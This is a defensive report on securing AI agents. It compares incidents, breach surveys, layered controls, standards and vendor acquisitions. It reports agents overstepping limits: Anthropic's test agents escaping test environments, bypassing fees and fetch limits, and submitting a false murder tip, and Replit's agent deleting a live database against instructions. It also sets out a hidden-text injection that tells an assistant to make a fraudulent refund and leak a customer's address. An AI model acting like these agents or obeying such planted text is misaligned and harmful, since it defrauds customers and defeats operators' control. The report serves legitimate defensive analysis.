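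Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since added for such tests. The classifier blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. It might have stopped the earlier incidents, but unlike a working network block, it would have let the agent through if it failed to detect the attempt.

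The other set involved everyday tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the cases into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a token or a fee to reach restricted data
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool that fetches web pages

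Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July when, on one page, it told the police that it might have seen someone near the scene of an unsolved killing. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

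Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's written instructions prohibited actions including logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, says Anthropic thinks clearer limits on targets, actions and network access might have avoided some of the failures. Anthropic also acknowledges that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it does not rely on instructions alone.

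Lemkin's experience supports that caution. An action control that lets a test agent read pages but not submit anything would have stopped the false tip, whatever the instructions left out. The link-shortening cases are less certain because the fetch tool already had limits. If those limits applied only to the first address, also checking the final destination would have closed the gap. Anthropic has taken the broader step of switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until its monitoring proves reliable.

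### The six cases compared

The last column rates the preventive control, on the assumption that engineers had set it up correctly.

| Case | Who caused it, and the harm | Controls in place | Earliest control that could have prevented it | What could have detected it or limited the damage | Would prevention have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers; no known theft | Injection classifier, link filter | Keeping outsiders' emails away from company files | Blocking outside addresses in answers | **Uncertain**; it depends on complete separation |
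| McHire | Researchers; up to 64 million applications exposed | Password | Access check on each record | Alert on an idle account that becomes active | Very likely |
| Salesloft Drift | Criminals; data theft, over 700 organisations potentially affected | Tokens, logs | Better protection of tokens at Salesloft | Alert on large exports; no passwords in support records | **Uncertain**; the intruders had months |
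| Replit | The agent; live database deleted, later restored | Written instruction, a way to restore data | No agent access to the live database | Restoring the data | Very likely |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | The agents; unauthorised access to outside systems | Simulated network | Network block, checked before each run | Live monitoring of tool calls | Very likely for the four incidents, **not** for the UK test |
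| Anthropic's October report | The agents; minimal impact, by Anthropic's account | Written instructions, limits on the fetch tool | Rule against submitting forms, enforced outside the model | Live monitoring of tool calls | Very likely for the false tip, **uncertain** for the rest |

### How the cases fit the breach statistics

The six cases were chosen for their different causes, so they can't show which cause is most common. Breach surveys cover more incidents, but their categories are easy to misread.

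IBM (2026) sponsored a study of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13% in the previous year's study (IBM, 2025). The sample included only breached organisations, so the share among all companies must be lower. IBM also reports that a quarter of malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", but this means that the attackers used AI, mostly for impersonation and malware, so the figure does not measure attacks on companies' own AI.

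The most common causes of the AI breaches were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). Both resemble McHire and Drift more than EchoLeak. If the percentages refer only to organisations with an AI breach, 27% is about 33 organisations, so small differences between causes mean little.

Joos (2026) highlights another IBM finding, that 92% of firms with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for AI. This would be much weaker evidence that access controls prevent incidents if most firms without such an incident had equally poor controls. Weak oversight does seem widespread. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 68% of IBM's sample had no governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI.

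Verizon's annual report covers breaches of every kind, not only those involving AI. The incidents in the 2026 edition date from November 2024 to October 2025 and come from police forces, incident response firms and other contributors (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and through stolen or misused credentials in 13% (eSecurity Planet, *2026 Verizon DBIR*).

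Third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, the figure that best matches the six cases. Copilot, McHire, Drift and Replit all ran on a supplier's systems, where the customer could not install its own controls. Suppliers can also be slow to fix problems. Help Net Security reports that, in Verizon's data, half of the weak passwords and permission errors at third parties took close to eight months to fix.

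Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) also reports that employees' use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%, but later describes the 45% as employees who frequently use AI tools, which could include approved ones. IBM's 43% figure for shadow AI is, according to TechCentral.ie, the share of security incidents that involved shadow AI, which doesn't mean that shadow AI caused them.

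The surveys support fixing permissions and integrations. But neither company's announcement gives a figure for prompt injection, so the surveys can't show how much more common those failures are than successful injections.

### Incidents that nobody publishes

Public reports can make injections look more common than permission failures even when they are rarer. Researchers have good reason to publish a clever injection, but a company that left a database open usually has no reason to disclose it unless the law requires it to report the breach. Suppose that in one year 100 companies lose data through bad permissions and 10 through injections. If the public hears about 5% of the permission failures and 80% of the injections, it will know of five permission failures and eight injections.

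A company that keeps poor records could make the opposite error. It may see that its assistant sent a file to a stranger but never find the hidden instruction that caused this, and might then report the incident as a misconfiguration or an employee's mistake.

Anthropic's search for similar incidents shows how much work it takes to find unnoticed failures. Its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three break-ins but left out the transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity. The retailer deletes its logs after 90 days, so by August it would have had no record of an incident in January.

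Incident records also leave out the attacks that controls blocked, so any control in place during an incident looks ineffective. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier, but nobody outside Microsoft knows how many malicious emails that classifier had stopped.

### What the record can and cannot decide

Despite these biases, the cases support enforcing limits outside the model before relying on written instructions. Replit's agent ignored a clear instruction, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did something its instructions didn't mention. Withholding the permissions they used would have stopped both. This conclusion follows from how each incident happened, so it doesn't depend on how common such incidents are.

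Integrations deserve the same early attention. The retailer could list every outside service that holds a token for its mailbox, customer records or shared drive, cancel unused tokens and restrict the rest to the data each service needs. This costs little and would have reduced the harm from a theft like the one at Salesloft, though the retailer could not have prevented the break-in.

Real incidents also provide some of the best evidence for attack testing. EchoLeak and McHire seem to have ended without a criminal theft because researchers attacked the systems and reported what they found. But customers were already using both products by then, and McHire's fault was simple enough for a routine test to catch before launch.

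The cases are much less helpful for choosing between products. None of the six shows what a customer's gateway would have added, since the failures happened inside suppliers' systems or test environments. McHire and Drift are good reasons to review accounts and tokens, but an ordinary access review might have found the same faults as a specialised AI-SPM tool. The value of content detectors is also unsettled. To measure it, companies would have to publish how many real attacks their detectors blocked, how many they missed, and how many harmless messages they blocked.

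## How the tools are joined, and whether one supplier should provide them all

When an AI-SPM tool finds the marketing team's unapproved assistant, somebody has to tell the testers and the platform engineers. The retailer needs six such links, each with a named owner.

| From | To | What passes between them | Owner | Monthly check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-SPM | Offensive testing | New assistants, with their tools and permissions | Security tester | Every assistant in the inventory has a recent test date |
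| Offensive testing | Runtime controls | Proposed rules, and successful attacks as regression tests | Assistant's lead engineer | Each confirmed finding has a fix and a test |
| Runtime controls | Offensive testing | Confirmed alerts, with the text of the attack | Security tester | Last month's real attacks are in the test set |
| AI gateway | Runtime controls | The policy for each application | Platform engineer | The policy version in the logs is the approved one |
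| AI gateway | Incident investigators | Logs of model requests and tool calls | Security analyst | The analyst can follow one sample email from start to finish |
| AI gateway | AI-SPM | Keys, models and tools that appear in traffic | Cloud engineer | No active key is missing from the inventory |

Most of these owners depend on the information they receive, so they are likely to notice if it stops.

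For the marketing assistant, one cycle might take two weeks. The inventory shows that the assistant reads suppliers' manuals, so the tester hides an instruction in a copy of one and gets it to recommend a fake repair website. The lead engineer restricts links in the assistant's answers to the retailer's own pages and keeps the altered manual as a regression test. If a customer later triggers the new rule with a different trick, the tester adds the customer's text to the next round.

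A person should approve anything that moves from an alert into a rule or a detector's training data. Otherwise an attacker could send hundreds of obvious attacks that all mention a popular kettle, until the detector learns to block customers who mention it.

### Formats that separate products can share

Products from different suppliers can work together if they describe an agent's actions in the same way. Microsoft has published the Agent Control Specification, an open format for policies that apply while an agent runs. It defines eight points where an application can check a policy, including before and after each model call and each tool call. The application sends the policy engine the proposed step, the session history and any results from content detectors. The policy then allows the step, allows it with a warning, blocks it or passes it to a person.

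The retailer could use this to combine two weak signals. Suppose its detector blocks emails that score above 0.9. An email that scores 0.6 gets through, but the policy could send any refund that follows it to a manager, while refunds after low-scoring emails go ahead automatically. The detector and the policy engine can come from different companies.

This only works if the application supplies the right facts. Each check is independent, so a policy can't account for an earlier tool call that the application left out of the history. The format is also new, and Microsoft's worked example has a beta version number.

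A separate project with a similar name, *Agent Control Standard*, covers more of the links in the table. It uses OpenTelemetry for traces, the common format OCSF for security events, and existing formats for bills of materials. Its developers did not plan to support refusing or changing MCP calls until version 3, so a buyer should ask which parts a product supports today.

Zenity, the agent security company, was the press contact for the standard's launch. The project is now part of OWASP, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. The move to OWASP matters more now that F5, which sells application and network security, has agreed to buy Zenity, because F5's competitors would be reluctant to adopt a format that F5 controlled.

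### One hidden instruction, layer by layer

A stranger emails the retailer about a broken kettle and attaches a PDF receipt. The receipt contains instructions, in white text on the white page, for the assistant to refund $180 from another customer's order, number 7730, to a new card and to include that customer's address in the reply. In the table, the model is assumed to obey any instruction that reaches it.

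| Layer | Information available | What it can do | If it fails | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-SPM, weeks earlier | The assistant's keys, tools and document index | Report that the payment key has no limit | The key stays more powerful than the job requires | Dated finding with an owner |
| Offensive testing, before release | A copy of the assistant and invented attachments | Show that hidden text in a PDF reaches the model | Engineers learn of the weakness from a real attack | Test case, model version and result |
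| AI gateway | The full prompt and the assistant's virtual key | Hold the request while a detector checks it | Failing closed delays the email; failing open lets it through unchecked | Request log with the policy version |
| Content detector on the input | The wording of the email and attachment | Quarantine the email | The model reads the instruction and obeys | Score, threshold and detector version |
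| Action control on lookups | The sender's verified address and the requested record | Refuse the lookup | The model receives another customer's address | Refused call and the rule behind it |
| Action control on refunds | The order's owner, the amount and the card | Refuse the refund | The retailer loses $180 | Refused call and the rule behind it |
| Content detector on the reply | The reply and, if the application supplies it, the sender's own record | Hold a reply that contains an unfamiliar address | The address leaves the company | Held reply and the reason |
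| Live monitoring | The order of all the steps | Alert staff or pause the assistant | Nobody searches for the same attachment in other emails | Trace of the whole run |

The two action controls don't have to recognise the attack, and they also produce better evidence than the detectors. Genuine complaints about kettles rarely lead to a lookup of someone else's record, so a refused lookup gives staff good reason to read the email and search for others like it.

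To connect these records, the application should give each email an identifier on arrival and pass that identifier to every tool. Without one, an investigator would have to match eight sets of records by time, which is hard when the company receives more than one email a minute.

### What to adopt first

A small firm might have 20 employees, one assistant and no security specialist. Its best first steps cost little and don't depend on a security product:

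1. List the AI services in use and the accounts they can reach, then cancel unused tokens. A spreadsheet is enough.
2. Put limits in the code of the assistant's tools. A refund function that checks the order's owner and the amount also stops attacks that nobody has thought of.
3. Keep logs, and set spending limits with the model supplier and the payment provider. The limits cap the loss from a stolen key, and the logs help the firm find out what happened.
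4. Attack the assistant before launch with a free testing tool and a few dozen handwritten emails.
5. Switch on a content detector, starting with outgoing messages. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each offer one as a cloud service, so the firm may not need another supplier.

The firm can put off adding the gateway until it has a second application or model supplier. While it has only one assistant, a separate AI-SPM product would mostly repeat what the spreadsheet already shows.

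A large firm with 200 AI applications should begin differently:

1. Run an automated inventory and assign an owner to each system. Nobody can compile a reliable list by hand at this size.
2. Require new applications to use a gateway, then move the old ones. Every month of delay adds more keys to replace later.
3. Put action controls on agents that can pay money, delete data or send customers' details outside the company.
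4. Attack those agents regularly, and check whether each weakness also affects the other applications.
5. Run content detectors in shadow mode, and let them block only after staff have measured the false alarms.
6. Extend monitoring to purchased agents and employees' computers.

The first three steps can overlap. If the firm already knows of an agent that can move money, it should limit that agent's permissions without waiting for the full inventory.

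Gartner's *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* recommends a similar order for large organisations, starting with enforceable policies, then an inventory, then controls on data access, and ending with continuous monitoring and enforcement. A small firm can combine the first and last steps, since a $200 limit in the refund function is both a policy and its enforcement.

### Gartner's layers, OWASP's risks and NIST's controls

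Three published schemes cover much of this field, but they classify different things. Gartner's AI trust, risk and security management (TRiSM) divides the technology into four layers. The top two, according to Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, are AI governance, and AI runtime inspection and enforcement. Gartner considers these new to AI and expects them to merge partly into one market. The bottom two apply traditional technology to AI. Monitaur is a supplier named in Gartner's guide and offers the guide as marketing. The scheme is more useful for spotting a missing kind of product than for judging whether a product works.

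*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which is separate from OWASP's list for LLM applications, covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust in agents, and rogue agents. It matches most of these risks with a known incident or exploit.

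The match is sometimes debatable. They file Replit's deleted database under rogue agents, for example, but a company that treated it as a problem of identity and privileges would reach the fix sooner. OWASP's principle of "least agency" supports that reading. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the principle as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task.

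NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, through overlays, each of which selects controls and adjusts them for one type of system. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence". NIST changed only the project's name and left its earlier documents as they were.

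The project covers five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures, and postponed the first drafts to the quarter that ended in June. The project page still listed no public draft on 20 October. The volume on agents comes last, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

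The outline is still a reasonable checklist. Its controls include least privilege, a baseline configuration, vulnerability scanning and real-time monitoring, and it lists penetration testing, output filtering and fail-safe procedures as further candidates. But the overlays are voluntary, and the outline builds on NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems, which few small firms have in place.

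| | Gartner TRiSM | OWASP Top 10 for agents | NIST overlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it classifies | Layers of technology | Risks | Security controls |
| Where the hidden receipt instruction fits | Runtime inspection and enforcement | Goal hijacking, then tool misuse | Least privilege and real-time monitoring |
| Best use at the retailer | Finding gaps between products | Choosing goals for attack tests | Writing requirements that an auditor can check |
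| Main limitation | Doesn't show which controls work | Doesn't measure how often each risk occurs | No published volume on agents yet |

The retailer could start with OWASP's list, which is free and already covers agents, and return to NIST's overlays when the volume on agents comes out.

### The main acquisitions of 2025 and 2026

Large security companies have been buying the specialists in this field. Some of these deals have not yet closed.

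| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI ($180 million) | Content detection and attack testing |
| Second half of 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Content detection |
| Second half of 2025 | Zscaler | SplxAI | AI security platform |
| Second half of 2025 | Veeam | Securiti AI ($1.7 billion) | Data security |
| January 2026 | CrowdStrike | SGNL | Access decisions based on identity and device |
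| 2026 | F5 | SurePath AI | Discovery of AI use |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | Security and compliance checks |
| August 2026 | Fortinet | Virtue AI | Automated testing and runtime protection |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode ($495 million together) | Monitoring, content detection and attack testing |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity (about $700 million) | Agent monitoring, permissions and posture |

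F5 announced both of its acquisition prices itself, the first in a press release carried by Al Bawaba, *F5 to acquire CalypsoAI to bring advanced AI guardrails to large enterprises*. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) attributes the $495 million figure to the Wall Street Journal. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing and Governing AI Agents At Scale Through A Unified AI Gateway* describes the company's plan to build Portkey's AI gateway into its security platform, Prisma AIRS.

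The buyers are merging too. CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Zscaler, which owns SplxAI, for $43.9 billion, so SplxAI's customers may soon be dealing with the company's third owner in little more than a year. By 20 November 2026, 28 of the 102 products in the Agent Security Index had been acquired or belonged to a parent company.

### The case for one platform

The best argument for a single platform is that each tool can make better decisions with information from the others. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, quotes F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand: "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action." In Anand's example, an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. The agent follows the instruction and exposes files and passwords, and it has permission for every step.

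Anand says F5 can block traffic but lacks information about the agent's purpose, while Zenity has that information but can block actions only where other companies' software allows it. Together, they should let the agent read the invitation and ignore the hidden instruction. F5 also plans to use its traffic data to train Zenity's models of normal behaviour. Similarly, CrowdStrike plans to use the results of Dreadnode's attack tests to inform security recommendations in the CrowdStrike product that keeps an inventory of agents.

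These are plans, and neither company has published results from the combined products. Simple cases also don't require a shared platform. For example, if the marketing assistant requests a refund, a gateway can block the request because refunds are not on that assistant's list of tools.

Shared context is more valuable when the right decision depends on earlier steps. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with permission to post in Slack. Posting a meeting summary is safe, but the same permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A gateway that checks each call separately would miss the difference. A single platform could link the reading and the posting without extra work if the supplier has integrated the products it bought.

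### The case for several products

A company that buys everything from one supplier is also exposed to that supplier's failures. One stolen administrator account might let an attacker switch off the detector, loosen the refund rules and delete the logs. A malicious update can also come through a supplier's official release process, as the LiteLLM compromises showed. With separate suppliers, either attack would usually disable only one layer, although two detectors with similar training may still miss the same emails.

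Using separate products also adds ways for the service to fail. Suppose each product works 99.9% of the time and the assistant stops whenever any of them fails. One product would cause about nine hours of downtime a year, and three that fail independently would cause about 26 (1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3% of the year). The retailer can tolerate that more easily for emails, which can wait, than for live chat.

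Specialists may also build better tools. F5's decision in 2025 to buy CalypsoAI, a specialist, suggests that specialists had something its own platform lacked. F5's chief executive nevertheless argued at the time that traditional firewalls and single-purpose products "can't keep up", ChannelDrive's *F5 to acquire CalypsoAI to bring advanced AI guardrails for enterprise* reports.

Attack testing is the clearest case for a separate supplier. A company that sells both a detector and the test of that detector has an incentive to make the test easy. F5 already sells both, and CrowdStrike will if its purchases go through. The retailer could use the platform's tests every week and have an outsider attack the assistant before major releases.

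The last argument for using separate suppliers is the freedom to change them, but the acquisitions weaken it. A company that chose CalypsoAI for content detection, SurePath AI for discovery and Zenity for monitoring would have ended up with a single supplier, although the three were independent when it chose them. Owners can also stop maintaining a product, as happened in July 2026 with LLM Guard, a corporate-owned open-source detector.

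Keeping their own rules, test cases and logs in open formats therefore protects buyers more than choosing a particular number of suppliers. Microsoft's specification, for example, lets the same policy file run in Python and Node programs.

The retailer can buy a platform for inventory and monitoring, where shared context helps most, but it should keep the refund rules in its own code and copy the logs to a store that the platform's administrators can't change. Someone who stole a platform account could then see a lot of information, but couldn't approve refunds or erase the copied logs.

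### Running costs and duplicate alerts

Linking separate products adds labour costs to the licence fees. Suppose each of the retailer's six links takes an engineer eight days to build and three days a year to maintain. If the retailer spreads the building work over three years, the links take 34 days a year (48 ÷ 3 + 18), or $20,400 at $600 a day. A platform that removed all of this work would be worth up to $20,400 a year more than the separate products. The real saving would be smaller, because the retailer would still have to connect the platform to its order database and payment provider.

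Duplicate alerts can take up much more staff time. The application includes the customer's email in each of its four requests to the model, so a detector may flag the same harmless sentence four times. With a 1% false positive rate, the support assistant's 80 false alarms a day could come from only 20 emails. If staff spend three minutes on each alarm, grouping the alarms by email would cut the work from four hours a day to one, saving about 137 eight-hour days a year.

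Grouping alarms requires only the shared email identifier. A platform may group them automatically, but one made of several acquired products may show the same attack in four different windows. A buyer can check this in a demonstration by sending one malicious email and counting the alerts.

More tools also add delay. Fiddler says its detector adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request it reviews, or up to about a third of a second over the four requests in the kettle refund. Lasso Security, another supplier, says its new detector takes less than five milliseconds. These are the suppliers' own figures, and they don't measure how many attacks the detectors catch.

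### Measures of success

Instead of counting blocked messages, which include false alarms, the retailer should track a few figures that it can act on:

- the share of AI systems with an owner and a test in the last 90 days
- the number of forbidden refunds that succeed in the monthly attack test, which should be zero
- the share of alarms that staff confirm as real, counted once per email
- the share of harmless emails that the controls delay or block
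- the median time from a confirmed finding to a fix that passes its regression test

The last figure is the best test of how well the tools are linked. If an attack test finds a hole in the refund rule and the hole is still there a month later, a better detector won't help much. The target has to come with the regression test, or engineers may meet it by closing findings before the holes are fixed.

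No published study seems to compare one platform with several separate products on successful attacks, false alarms or cost. The Agent Security Index has space for laboratory results, but in November these were still marked as pending for F5, Check Point, Fortinet and other suppliers.

Until someone publishes such a comparison, a large buyer can run its own. It could put the same 300 attacks and 500 harmless emails through each arrangement, then record how many forbidden actions succeed and how many harmless emails get the wrong result. It should also measure how long staff take to trace and fix each successful attack, since the supposed advantage of a platform is that its parts work together.
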